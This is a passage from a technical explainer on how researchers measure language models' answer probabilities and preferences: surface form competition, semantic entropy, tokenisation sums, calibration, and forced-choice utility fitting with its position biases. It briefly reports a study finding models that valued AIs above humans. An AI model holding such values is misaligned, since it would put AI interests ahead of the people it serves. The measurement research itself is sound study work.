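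Awkward wording may have hidden an improvement in raw scoring. PMI should in theory choose the same answers in both versions, yet its accuracy with the largest model fell from 89.2% to 83.6%. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this partly to less natural phrasing. If reversal also lowered raw scoring's accuracy by 5.6 points, removing competition could have raised it by 4. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

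### When other wordings can't change the answer

Better accuracy from PMI doesn't prove that competition was the problem, so Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, set out to measure competition directly. For each listed option y, let G(y) be the set of all strings that mean the same, including y itself. The amount of competition is then

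SFC = Σ [P(G(y) | x) − P(y | x)], summing over the listed options

This is the probability that goes to unlisted wordings of the listed answers. Nobody can list every synonym, so they calculate an upper limit instead. If PMA is the total probability of the listed strings, then SFC can be at most 1 − PMA. (No option may be the beginning of another, or the total would count some text twice.)

Competition can't have changed which option scores highest if

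1 − PMA < P(best option | x) − P(second-best option | x)

For example, if "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.1 is left for all other strings. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for puddles would be only 0.45. In the made-up example above, the two strings had probabilities of 0.012 and 0.08, which left 0.908, so competition could easily have reversed the order. But failing the condition doesn't prove that the order was reversed, because the remaining probability might belong to replies such as "I don't know".

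Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 fields. Listing the options in the prompt, along with one worked example, greatly increased the probability of the listed strings. With two examples, competition between wordings could have affected at most 5% of the answers from models trained to follow instructions. In the formula at the start, listing the options raises P(y | m, x), because the prompt shows which wording to use, while the question mainly changes P(m | x). Their MMLU results without worked examples fit this. Showing only the options raised their total probability (PMA) from about 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question raised it by only 3 more points but improved accuracy by 12 points.

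If competition between wordings were the main cause of errors, accuracy should have risen with PMA, the total probability given to the answer choices. It did for FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, which had further training after text prediction, with correlations across prompts between 0.86 and 1. For GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, which were trained only to predict text, the correlation was negative on all three tests. These two models did best with the plain question, which gave the answer choices the least probability but looked most like ordinary text. Listing the choices may have made it clearer which strings to use but made the task harder for these models to follow. Even when a prompt meets the condition, that doesn't establish that the model would have favoured the same meaning before it saw the list.

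PMI always improved accuracy when the prompt didn't list the options, but it usually reduced accuracy for the two strongest models when the prompt listed them. Wiegreffe and colleagues also note that PMI introduces a new kind of competition, because a string that answers many questions gets a lower score for each of them. They recommend PMI without a list for models trained only on text prediction. For models trained on instructions, they recommend listing the options with letters and comparing the letters' raw probabilities.

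### Newer models and several wordings

Developers still compare the probabilities of answer strings, especially to test a model during its initial training, before it can follow instructions. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) studied which methods are reliable at this stage. Scoring the text of each answer worked better for models with 2 billion parameters, while comparing option letters became more competitive as models got larger. Two reasonable evaluation methods ranked six Norwegian models, each trained on a different collection of text, in largely opposite orders. The methods also differed in other ways, including how they combined results across tests, so wording alone can't explain the reversal.

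*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) handles competition between wordings through careful prompts rather than a corrected score. It keeps the format consistent and checks several forms of response, which helps with variants such as a capital letter or a leading space, but not with paraphrases it doesn't check.

To isolate the effect of wording, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text, then tested each in its own language. If the translation kept all the information, the models should know the same things. On ARC Easy, however, the English model with 1 billion parameters scored 5.3 points higher than its Spanish counterpart with raw scoring. The usual corrections did not remove the gap, which was 5.9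 points with an average over characters, 8.0 with an average over tokens and 4.4 with PMI.

Much of that gap came from the prompts, which used English labels such as "Question" for both models. With labels in each model's own language and five worked examples, the gap in raw scores averaged only 2.3 points over three training runs. Janeiro and colleagues then had another language model write several paraphrases of every option, and scored each option by its most probable wording. This method, ParaEval, reduced the gap to 0.3 points. On MMLU, it reduced the gap from 2.7 points to 0.5, and both models' scores rose.

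Rewording one answer can reverse its ranking against another. On one question, the 1-billion-parameter English model gave the correct answer, "parasite-host", a log probability of −4.2 and the wrong answer "mutualism" −3.6. Rewording the correct answer as "parasitism" raised it to −0.5. Rewording can also help a wrong answer. "The amount of distance traveled during motion" had a log probability of −20.8, but the paraphrase "distance traveled" had −4.4 and overtook the correct answer, "the direction of the motion", at −7.2. In English, ParaEval corrected 102 answers on ARC Easy but made 149 correct answers wrong. Evidently, some of the original correct answers had depended on the wrong options being clumsily worded.

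This comparison is fair only if the paraphrase means the same as the original. The paraphrasing model turned "Genes are able to disappear and reappear in later generations" into "Genes can skip generations", which is arguably a different and more plausible claim. The human check covered only 20 paraphrases in each language.

Larger models are also sensitive to wording. Janeiro and colleagues tested four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B. Accuracy rose by 5 to 9 points when they scored only the correct answer by its best paraphrase. This overstates how much the models know, because only the correct answer gets several chances. When every option had paraphrases, the gap between English and Spanish shrank by 14% to 32%. These models hadn't learned from matched texts, so the rest of the gap may reflect real differences in knowledge.

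But choosing the most probable wording doesn't remove the effect of multiplicity. Suppose a model gives one answer a total probability of 0.6, spread evenly over six wordings, and another answer 0.2 in a single wording. Each wording of the first answer has a probability of only 0.1, so ParaEval picks the second, although the model is three times as likely to give the first.

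## Adding up probability over wordings that mean the same

The direct way to account for paraphrases is to add up the probabilities of all the wordings of an answer. As Wiegreffe and colleagues point out, this requires a complete list of the wordings, which we rarely have. Sampling doesn't require a list. If a model answers a question fifty times and thirty of its replies mean "a bath", the total probability of that answer is about 0.6, however many wordings the replies use.

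### Semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses this idea to detect when a language model's answer is uncertain. A model that is guessing tends to give different answers each time. But a model that reliably gives the right answer may also word it in many different ways, so the entropy of its strings can be misleadingly high. The paper proposes measuring the entropy of the meanings instead, which it calls semantic entropy. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) develops the method further.

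The procedure starts by sampling several answers to the same question, usually ten. A program then puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true too. It checks this with a second language model, which reads the question along with the answers. The question is necessary because "Paris" makes no claim on its own, but means the same as "The capital of France is Paris" when it answers a question about France's capital. Sameness of meaning is transitive, so the program compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group. Finally, it estimates the total probability P(c) of each group c and calculates

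semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

For example, suppose ten samples answer a question about Australia's capital as follows:

| Answer | Number of samples |
|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 2 |
| "It's Canberra" | 2 |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra" | 2 |
| "Australia's capital is Canberra" | 1 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 1 |
| "That would be Canberra" | 1 |
| "Sydney" | 1 |

The string entropy is 1.89, not far below the maximum of 2.30 for ten different strings. But nine of the samples mean Canberra and one means Sydney, so the semantic entropy is only 0.33. The remaining 1.56 is uncertainty about wording. If the seven strings had named seven different cities, the semantic entropy would also have been 1.89.

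### Counting samples or adding their probabilities

The main version of Farquhar and colleagues' method adds up the probabilities of the sampled strings in each group, then rescales the totals to sum to 1. A simpler version counts the samples in each group, which also works when a developer doesn't disclose probabilities. They found that the two versions detected errors about equally well.

Counting samples, however, is a better way to measure class probabilities. Suppose baths have a total probability of 0.6, spread evenly over 100 wordings, and "puddle" has 0.4 in a single wording. Ten samples might include six different wordings for baths and four copies of "puddle". Counting correctly gives 60% and 40%. Adding the probabilities of the different strings gives 0.036 for baths and 0.4 for puddles, or 8% and 92% after rescaling. The total for baths is too low because most of their many wordings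 were never sampled. Farquhar and colleagues also average the log probability over the tokens in each string, so their totals are not class probabilities even before rescaling.

The sampling settings also affect these totals. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at a temperature of 0.5, which balanced accurate answers against varied ones. But a low temperature shifts probability towards meanings with few wordings. Suppose one answer has six wordings with a probability of 0.1 each, another has a single wording with a probability of 0.2, and every wording is one token long. The first answer is three times as likely as the second at a temperature of 1, but only 1.5 times as likely at 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 but excluded the least likely tokens at each step, so a rare answer might never appear.

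### How well it detected errors

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of language models, on trivia questions and on questions about a supplied passage. The largest model, with 30 billion parameters, produced ten samples per trivia question, which contained an average of 1.9 different meanings when it answered correctly and 3.9 when it answered incorrectly. They evaluated semantic entropy using AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer gets a better confidence score than a random incorrect one, where guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.83 on the trivia questions and 0.77 on the passage questions, compared with 0.79 and 0.66 for counting the different meanings.

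Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, using 400 test questions from each. Semantic entropy predicted mistakes with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for string entropy and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. These models are several generations old, and the researchers noted that asking the model seemed to work better as models got larger. Semantic entropy's lead over string entropy supports the idea that variation in wording obscures uncertainty about the answer. But success at predicting mistakes doesn't establish that group totals measure preference.

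Later work revised how to estimate semantic entropy. Kuhn and colleagues averaged −log P(c) with equal weight for every group, whereas Farquhar and colleagues weight each group by its probability. For the Canberra example, the first formula gives 1.20 and the second gives 0.33. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) derives the measure from the theory of classification, arguing that the original lacked proper theoretical grounding. Its method also steers generation toward answers that differ in meaning, to make better use of each sample. These answers no longer appear in proportion to their probability, so estimating group totals requires reweighting them.

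### Deciding which answers mean the same

The group totals depend on how accurately the program judges whether answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues checked their program against 300 hand-labelled answers, and it was right 92.7% of the time on the trivia questions and 95.5% on the passages. If it had wrongly put "It's Canberra" in a separate group in the example above, the total for Canberra would have fallen from 90% to 70%, and the semantic entropy would have risen from 0.33 to 0.80.

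A test of whether two answers mean the same can also work as designed but be too strict for the question. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. Because the year doesn't entail the exact date, the program counted these as different meanings and treated the model as uncertain, though few people asking would care about the difference.

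When they applied the method to individual claims in biographies, they used a looser test, in which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This test would group the two BSkyB answers together, but it isn't transitive. "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 May 1998", although those two dates contradict each other, so the groups may depend on the order in which the program compares the answers.

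Other methods avoid a sharp boundary by using degrees of similarity, as with the soft communities in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. A formula that Gong and colleagues use to reward variety among metabolic repairs, after merging the equivalent ones, illustrates the idea:

entropy = −log(average similarity of two random samples)

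Suppose six of ten answers give the full date and four give only the year. If the two kinds count as entirely different, two random draws match 52% of the time and the entropy is 0.65. If their similarity is 0.9, the average similarity between draws is 0.95 and the entropy falls to 0.05. This measures how much the answers vary without assigning each one to a group. But it doesn't give a total probability for each answer, so it can't show which one the model favours.

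Even answers that entail each other can differ in ways that matter. "Your essay has two mistakes" and "Your essay has only two mistakes" report the same number, but the second is more encouraging. A model trained to encourage students may favour it for that reason, and adding their probabilities together hides this preference. Someone interested in tone can regroup the same samples by how encouraging they are, but the new totals still don't separate a preference for encouragement from a habit of using the word "only".

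### Answers that sampling misses

Sampling doesn't need to find every wording, because each sample counts towards its group even if no other sample has the same words. However, it may miss a rare meaning. If all the wordings of an answer have a total probability of 1%, ten samples will miss the answer 90% of the time, and fifty will miss it 61% of the time. An answer that doesn't appear in the samples may still have some probability, and comparing two rare answers takes many samples.

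Estimated totals for common answers are also noisy. If an answer has a class probability of 0.6, the standard error of the estimate is 0.15 with ten samples and 0.07 with fifty. A six-to-four split in ten samples is therefore weak evidence that a model favours either answer.

### When group totals match the chance of being right

A group's total estimates how often the model will give that answer, in any wording. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, investigated whether this total also matches the chance that the answer is right. They treat the largest group's total as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated over meanings if the largest group is right on 70% of the questions where its total is 70%, and likewise for other totals.

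They tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from several families on two sets of trivia or factual questions and two sets of maths problems. For each question, they showed the model five worked examples, then sampled fifty answers at a temperature of 1. In some tests the example answers were a word or phrase, and in others they were full sentences or step-by-step reasoning.

Base models, trained only to predict text, were well calibrated in nearly all the tests without step-by-step reasoning. This held for small and large models, and for both short answers and full sentences, although a sentence allows many more wordings. This supports using group totals, since the number of available wordings did not seem to distort them much.

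Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this happens because miscalibration leaves an easy way to improve a model's predictions. Text prediction trains a model to give the actual text a high probability, with a loss equal to its negative log probability. Suppose that, on some set of questions, the largest group has a total of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. If the model multiplied the probability of every string in that group by 6/7, and of every other string by 4/3, the totals would become 60% and 40%. The average loss would then fall by

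0.6 log(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023

They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss. The adjustment changes how much probability each meaning gets but keeps the relative probabilities of wordings that share a meaning.

The rest of the explanation is partly conjecture. A model writes one token at a time, so to make the adjustment it must estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model will learn the adjustment in training if this estimate is easy to learn. To test this, they trained small add-ons to five base models to predict each model's own final answers from the question alone, using one set of maths problems with each of the three answer styles. Where the add-on predicted the answers well, the original model tended to be well calibrated.

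### What further training and reasoning do to calibration

Many models with further training were miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model: a base model, one fine-tuned on example replies, and one fine-tuned and then trained with DPO. The base and fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the DPO version. This fits their theory, because fine-tuning on examples uses the same kind of loss as text prediction, but DPO doesn't. However, this comparison covers only one family of models, and the theory allows models with other kinds of training to be calibrated too.

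The earlier formula for training with a penalty towards a reference policy shows how rewards can cause overconfidence. Suppose a base model gives two answers probabilities of 70% and 30% on questions where the first is right 70% of the time, and it can't tell which questions are the exceptions. If training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the first answer averages 0.7 and the second 0.3. With τ = 0.1, the optimal policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of the first answer by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55, so its probability rises to 99% even though it is still right only 70% of the time. The policy gets more reward by giving the likelier answer almost every time, and the mild penalty does little to prevent this.

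Step-by-step reasoning can also disrupt calibration. On the maths problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. On one set, the most common answer was nearly always right, but many samples reached other answers, so its total probability was well below 100%. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that a model can't usually predict the answer to a hard problem before it has worked through the steps. Models with further training that reasoned step by step were underconfident on one set and overconfident on the other.

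### What a model favours and what is likely to be right

In the reward example, the 70% total before training matched the chance that the answer was right. The 99% total after training mainly reflected which answer earned more reward. It is overconfident as an estimate of correctness, but it accurately describes what the policy favours, because the policy will give that answer 99% of the time. As before, multiplying the rise in the log odds by τ recovers the difference in reward (4 × 0.1 = 0.4).

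When a question has no right answer, calibration can only mean that the totals match some record of what people write. If 70% of the travel advice in a base model's training text recommends trains, a model that predicts text well should recommend trains about 70% of the time in similar contexts. Such a model passes the encoding-invariance test, as the imitating policy does in the button example, but its totals needn't reflect a preference of its own.

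A high total also doesn't guarantee that a factual answer is correct. Farquhar and colleagues note that their method can't detect errors a model makes consistently, such as a popular misconception it learned from its training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect models to be less well calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A high total can therefore mean that an answer is well established, that many people wrongly believe it, or that later training rewarded it.

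Even where calibration holds, it is an average over many questions. A model with a total of 70% on every question would be calibrated if it were right on all of one half of the questions and only 40% of the other half. The results also cover only the largest group, so they don't establish that an answer with a total of 20% is twice as likely to be right as one with 10%. And calibration depends on the grouping, so a model could be calibrated for which city an answer names but not for how it describes the city.

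### One string with many token sequences

Checking whether two token sequences spell the same string takes no judgement, unlike deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary with the tokens "a", "ab", "b", "c", "ca" and "cab", which can spell "cab" in four ways: cab, ca/b, c/ab and c/a/b. A tokenizer always produces the same one, called the standard or canonical tokenisation, and researchers usually treat its probability as the probability of the string. The string's actual probability is the sum of the probabilities of all four.

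In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculate that the Llama 2 vocabulary can spell their abstract in more than 10²⁶⁷ ways. They prove that computing the exact total probability of a string's spellings is intractable in general, so researchers estimate it by importance sampling. They draw token sequences that spell the string, divide each sequence's probability under the model by the probability of drawing it, and average the results. Suppose the string "cab" has a probability of 0.08 as a single token, 0.02 as c/ab, and zero for its other spellings. If the sampler draws each of the first two half the time, the ratios are 0.16 and 0.04, and their average is the correct total, 0.10.

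Chirkova and colleagues estimated the sums for GPT-2 and BLOOM, two older language models. The table gives some of their results. The second column shows how much summing reduced the average negative log probability per character, and the third gives that reduction as a percentage.

| Model and text | Reduction in bits per character | Reduction in % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 0.0050 | 0.45% |
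| GPT-2, Twitter posts | 0.0307 | 1.56% |
| GPT-2, transcribed speeches | 0.0204 | 1.99% |
| BLOOM, French | 0.0008 | 0.10% |
| BLOOM, Basque | 0.0163 | 1.31% |

The effect was usually below 0.5%, and larger for unusual text and long, rare words. But even small differences in log probability add up over a long text. At 0.005 bits per character, a 20-character answer is about 7% more probable than its standard tokenisation alone. A 1,000-character text is about 32 times as probable, so the standard tokenisation accounts for only around 3% of the total. The standard tokenisation is therefore usually a good approximation for comparing short answers, but may not be for estimating the absolute probability of a long text.

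Geh and colleagues likewise found that the standard tokenisation held nearly all the probability of most short strings they examined. But in the Gemma model, the standard tokenisation of "tongueless" had 47% of the string's probability and another had 52%. For the invented-looking word "Hypnopaturist", the standard tokenisation had only 0.04% and another had 99.5%. Scoring only the standard tokenisation would make this string look about 2,500 times less likely than it is. A comparison of names could underestimate the probability of an unusual name in the same way, though common names would be less affected.

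Summing doesn't necessarily make a model's answers more accurate. Geh and colleagues improved three models' accuracy on question-answering tests by giving non-standard tokenisations extra weight. They report that the useful information was in this weighted mixture, not in the estimated sums. The mixture is not the probability that the model will produce the string, so the improvement doesn't show that competition among tokenisations caused the original errors.

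Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) found in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* that importance sampling often significantly underestimates the sum. The sampler usually generates sequences from the model itself, allowing only tokens that fit the string, which changes which sequences are likely. In their tests on five models, the rank correlation between the sampler's probabilities and the model's own was between 0.58 and 0.80.

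One proposal is to choose token sequences without running the model and then use the model only to score them, which is much faster than generating them. Much of the probability outside the standard token sequence belongs to sequences that differ only slightly from it, for example by splitting one token in two. Adding up the probabilities of distinct sequences of this kind gives a lower bound on the string's probability, and each further sequence brings the bound closer to the true value.

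None of this is necessary when researchers sample whole answers and count them by meaning. The program compares the answers as text, so all the token sequences for "Canberra" count towards the same group.

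## Asking a model to choose between two options

In the forced-choice method, researchers describe two outcomes in the prompt, label them A and B, and tell the model to reply with one letter. This avoids much of the trouble with wording because each outcome has a single reply, so its probability is no longer divided among paraphrases.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied what language models value by asking them which of two states of the world they would prefer. One option might be "You receive a pet parrot" and the other "AIs gain the legal right to own property". From the answers to many such questions, they fitted a utility to each outcome, a number that represents how highly the model ranks it.

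The letters that label the options are also an encoding. A model may reply "A" because it prefers the outcome labelled A, because it tends to pick the first option, or because it tends to answer with that letter. The descriptions of the outcomes are encodings too, since the same outcome, such as someone receiving a parrot, can be worded in many ways.

### A model that always answers "A"

The usual remedy is to ask each question in both orders and pool the answers, as Mazeika and colleagues did. Suppose a model always replies "A". It picks the parrot 100% of the time when the parrot comes first and 0% of the time when it comes second, so the pooled figure is 50%. The same happens with every other pair, so the model looks indifferent between all outcomes. Reporting each order separately exposes the habit, because a model that is really indifferent would pick the parrot about half the time in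 each order.

Even a weak habit of favoring the first option makes preferences look weaker than they are. Suppose the log odds of picking outcome x are v + b when x comes first and v − b when it comes second, where v depends on the two outcomes and b is the pull of the first position. The table shows the results for v = 1.

| Pull of the first position (b) | x picked when first | x picked when second | Pooled |
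|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| 3 | 98% | 12% | 55% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 0.7% | 50.3% |

Averaging the log odds of the two orders, instead of the percentages, gives 1 in every row. This recovers v exactly if the habit adds the same amount to every question, but it works only when the probabilities aren't 0 or 1. At temperature 0, a model always outputs the more likely letter. The last two rows then both become 100% and 0%, and no calculation can recover the preference for x from them.

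If option A always comes first, swapping the outcomes can't show whether the model favours the letter or the position. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) dealt with this by randomly labelling the options and presenting each pair in both orders.

### The first token and the written answer

Researchers can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token instead of sampling replies. The two methods agree if the model always starts with its chosen letter. But suppose "A" has a probability of 6%, "B" has 4% and the other 90% goes to "I", as in "I'd choose". Rescaling the two letters to add up to 100% gives A 60% and B 40%. If 80% of the replies that start with "I" end up choosing B, the model picks B 76% of the time. This is surface form competition again, because "B" and "I'd choose B" are two encodings of one answer.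 Instructing the model to reply with only a letter helps because it leaves less probability for other openings.

A third method is to have the model write out a probability for each option. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) did this with nine models in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asking, for example, how likely a traveller was to choose each of 300 airports. They cite Hu and Levy's (2023) argument that reading a model's probabilities directly is more faithful than asking about them, but reply that it concerns accuracy, whereas they wanted to know whether the distributions were reproducible.

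The most likely airports settled quickly over repeated requests. But Llama models of different sizes gave very different distributions, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence (which is zero for identical distributions) of 0.36 to 0.50. Changing the prompt, such as by describing a different traveller, produced smaller divergences of 0.13 to 0.33. The model generates the written percentages as text, so they may not match how often it would pick each airport.

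### Fitting a utility to the choices

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes and 23 models. They chose which pairs to ask about as they went along, concentrating on the most informative ones, and fitted a version of Thurstone's model. Each outcome has a normally distributed utility with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, so that

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. A model that picks x 73% of the time, for example, has a gap between the means of about 0.6 in units of the denominator.

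Larger models had more decisive preferences, which were more consistent when the same comparison appeared in a different form. They also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. For the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled triples were cycles. Random choices would produce 25%, because two of the eight possible results for three pairs are cycles. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. They also report disturbing values, including cases where a model valued AIs above humans.

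A habit of answering "A" can't explain such low cycle rates. A model with only this habit would have pooled figures of 50%, and choices sampled from them would form cycles a quarter of the time. But the habit could explain part of the trend in decisiveness. If larger models favor the first position less, their pooled figures will be further from 50% even if their preferences are no stronger.

Low cycle rates also don't rule out the possibility that the wording of the outcomes affects a model's choices. A model that always picked the shorter description would never produce a cycle, and a utility equal to minus the length would fit its choices perfectly. Blumer and colleagues found that models choosing among short answers often have strong leanings about length and alphabetical order. Transitivity shows that a model's choices follow a single ranking of the texts. To find out whether the model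 is also ranking the outcomes, researchers would have to reword the descriptions and see whether the utilities stay the same.

### Rewording the question

Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, tested part of this by rewording the question while keeping the options the same. They had eight models each make 20,000 comparisons between films from a list of 200, giving only each film's title and year. Between 3.8% and 12.7% of triples were cycles. The models chose critically admired films that few people had seen over box-office successes without critical acclaim 66% to 88% of the time, depending on the model.

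With the four larger models, they also varied the question, asking which film the model preferred, which it liked more, or which was closer to its taste. The rankings from these three wordings correlated with each other at 0.84 to 0.88 on average. Across all eight models, repeated runs with a single wording correlated at 0.83 to 0.93 on average, so changing the wording made little more difference than running the test again.

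With a fourth wording, the model chose which film it would recommend to a general audience. The resulting rankings had correlations of only 0.26 to 0.31 with those from the other three wordings, so the films a model picks as its favourites are a poor guide to the ones it will recommend. This doesn't undermine the first three wordings, because a film critic might also recommend films that aren't her favourites.

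A ranking that stays the same when the question is reworded may still be imitation. The best single predictor of a film's rank was its average user rating on the film website IMDb. Critical acclaim also helped predict rank, even after accounting for ratings and how widely known the films were. Jee and Shaw suggest that reviews, lists and scholarly writing have shaped the models' answers, and they make no claim about internal dispositions. Such a model would resemble the policy that imitates people's button presses, which passes the encoding-invariance test but doesn't necessarily prefer anything.

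### One ranking or several

Even with a fixed wording and order, a model's choices may not fit a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues had seven open-weight models compare pairs of items from four sets of 50. The models chose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the city with more people, and the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

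The test was strong stochastic transitivity. If x beats y and y beats z, each at least half the time, then x should beat z at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two rates. The models violated this more than chance would explain, even within a single wording and order. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

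Some violations of the condition are consistent with Mazeika and colleagues' method. The condition holds for models in which every item has the same distribution of errors, but their model allows some outcomes to have more variable utilities than others. Suppose x has a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 1, while y and z have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1. Then x beats y 54% of the time and y beats z almost always, but x beats z only 86% of the time. This violates the condition even though the three outcomes have a single ranking. A cycle like the one with the athlete is stronger evidence against the method, provided it isn't a sampling accident, because in their model the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

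Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings and that each answer comes from one of them at random, except for a share of answers that are coin flips. Rankings that are each consistent can combine into a cycle, as the rankings of the three groups of people did in Procaccia and colleagues' counterexample. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. For the sacrifice question, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

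The same analysis found an effective number of 4.9 for OLMo 3 7B on city populations, which have only one correct ranking. The separate rankings here are more likely to be different ways of guessing than different values, and some of the rankings found for moral questions could also be ways of guessing.

### Adding neutral replies

A model forced to choose between two options outputs a letter even if it has no preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when models can also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". It ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for 24 models in two ways. The stated preferences came from asking directly which of two values mattered more, and the revealed preferences came from choices in 3,000 dilemmas that set values against each other.

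When models had to choose between two options in both the direct questions and the dilemmas, the two resulting rankings often disagreed. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation between them was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers to the direct questions and those answers were left out of the ranking. But when models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

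The first change supports reading some forced choices as preferences, because the comparisons on which a model volunteered an answer better predicted its choices in dilemmas. The second change is harder to interpret because many models were neutral so often in the dilemmas that they gave few decisive answers to build a ranking from. A low correlation may therefore be mostly noise.

Models gave neutral answers to the direct questions between 48.2% and 100% of the time. A model that picked at random among the two values and the two neutral replies would be neutral half the time, so a rate near 50% isn't evidence of indifference. Random picking can't explain rates near 100%, but training might. Jee and Shaw point out that developers train models to hedge when asked for value judgements, so "Depends" may be a learned reply to moral questions, whether or not the model would choose consistently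 if it had to.

### What an even split can mean

Suppose a model picks x over y exactly half the time. It may be indifferent, meaning it ranks them equally. It may have no settled ranking, as when someone can't say whether a career in law is better or worse than one in music. It may switch between two opposite rankings. Or it may always answer "A", with x labelled "A" in half the trials.

Philosophers distinguish indifference from the lack of a ranking by slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent between two holidays should take the first if it comes with an extra £10, because she values the holidays equally and the money makes the first option better. Someone with no settled ranking may remain undecided, even though she would rather have the first holiday with the £10 than without it.

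The table applies this test to a model, with an improvement worth 1 at τ = 1. It assumes the improvement is too small to reverse either of the opposite rankings.

| Reason for the even split | x picked when first | x picked when second | Pooled, after improving x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference, with softmax choice | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| No settled ranking | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two opposite rankings, used equally often | 50% | 50% | 50% |
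| Always answering "A" | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The improvement test separates indifference from the other explanations, but a habit of answering "A" shows up only when the results for each order are viewed separately. A single pair isn't enough to distinguish two opposite rankings from no ranking. That requires more pairs, for example to check whether the choices fall into consistent groups.

A small improvement can also be hard to detect. At τ = 10, an improvement of 1 raises the probability of x only to 52.5%, and it would take about 1,600 choices to put that figure two standard errors above 50%. The improvement might also be too small to affect the model's choices at all. Larger improvements help with both problems but may overturn a ranking that was previously firm.

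### Improving statements step by step

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a longer version of this test to check Mazeika and colleagues' claim of coherence. They took 100 statements from the earlier study and had a language model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, varying only the feature that made the outcome good or bad. A second model checked each series of seven versions. The tested models then compared every version with 30 other statements, ten times in each order, at temperature 0.

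If a model prefers x to y, it should also prefer an improved x to y. A ladder therefore passes against a given statement if its win rate never falls from one step to the next. The table shows the percentage that passed.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' preferences are. The mid-sized model was the most coherent, both with and without reasoning, so coherence didn't rise steadily with size. The gains from reasoning also matter when choosing whether to measure first tokens or written answers. A model can give one answer when it must reply immediately and another after reasoning, so the probability of an immediate "A" may not predict its answer after reasoning.

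Strict monotonicity, as Ajayi and colleagues call this measure, is harsh because a ladder fails if the win rate falls at any one of its six steps. If dips were independent, a pass rate of 74% would mean the win rate fell at about 5% of steps, and a pass rate of 41% would mean about 14%. Many of the failures may therefore be small dips in an otherwise rising curve, which is why they also measured overall trends.

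But a model that always answers "A" would pass this measure on every ladder, because its pooled win rate is 50% for all seven versions and so never falls. A second test in the study would detect this. Models also had to choose between two versions from the same ladder, in both orders, and one that always answered "A" would pick the better version only half the time.

### Agents trained to split evenly

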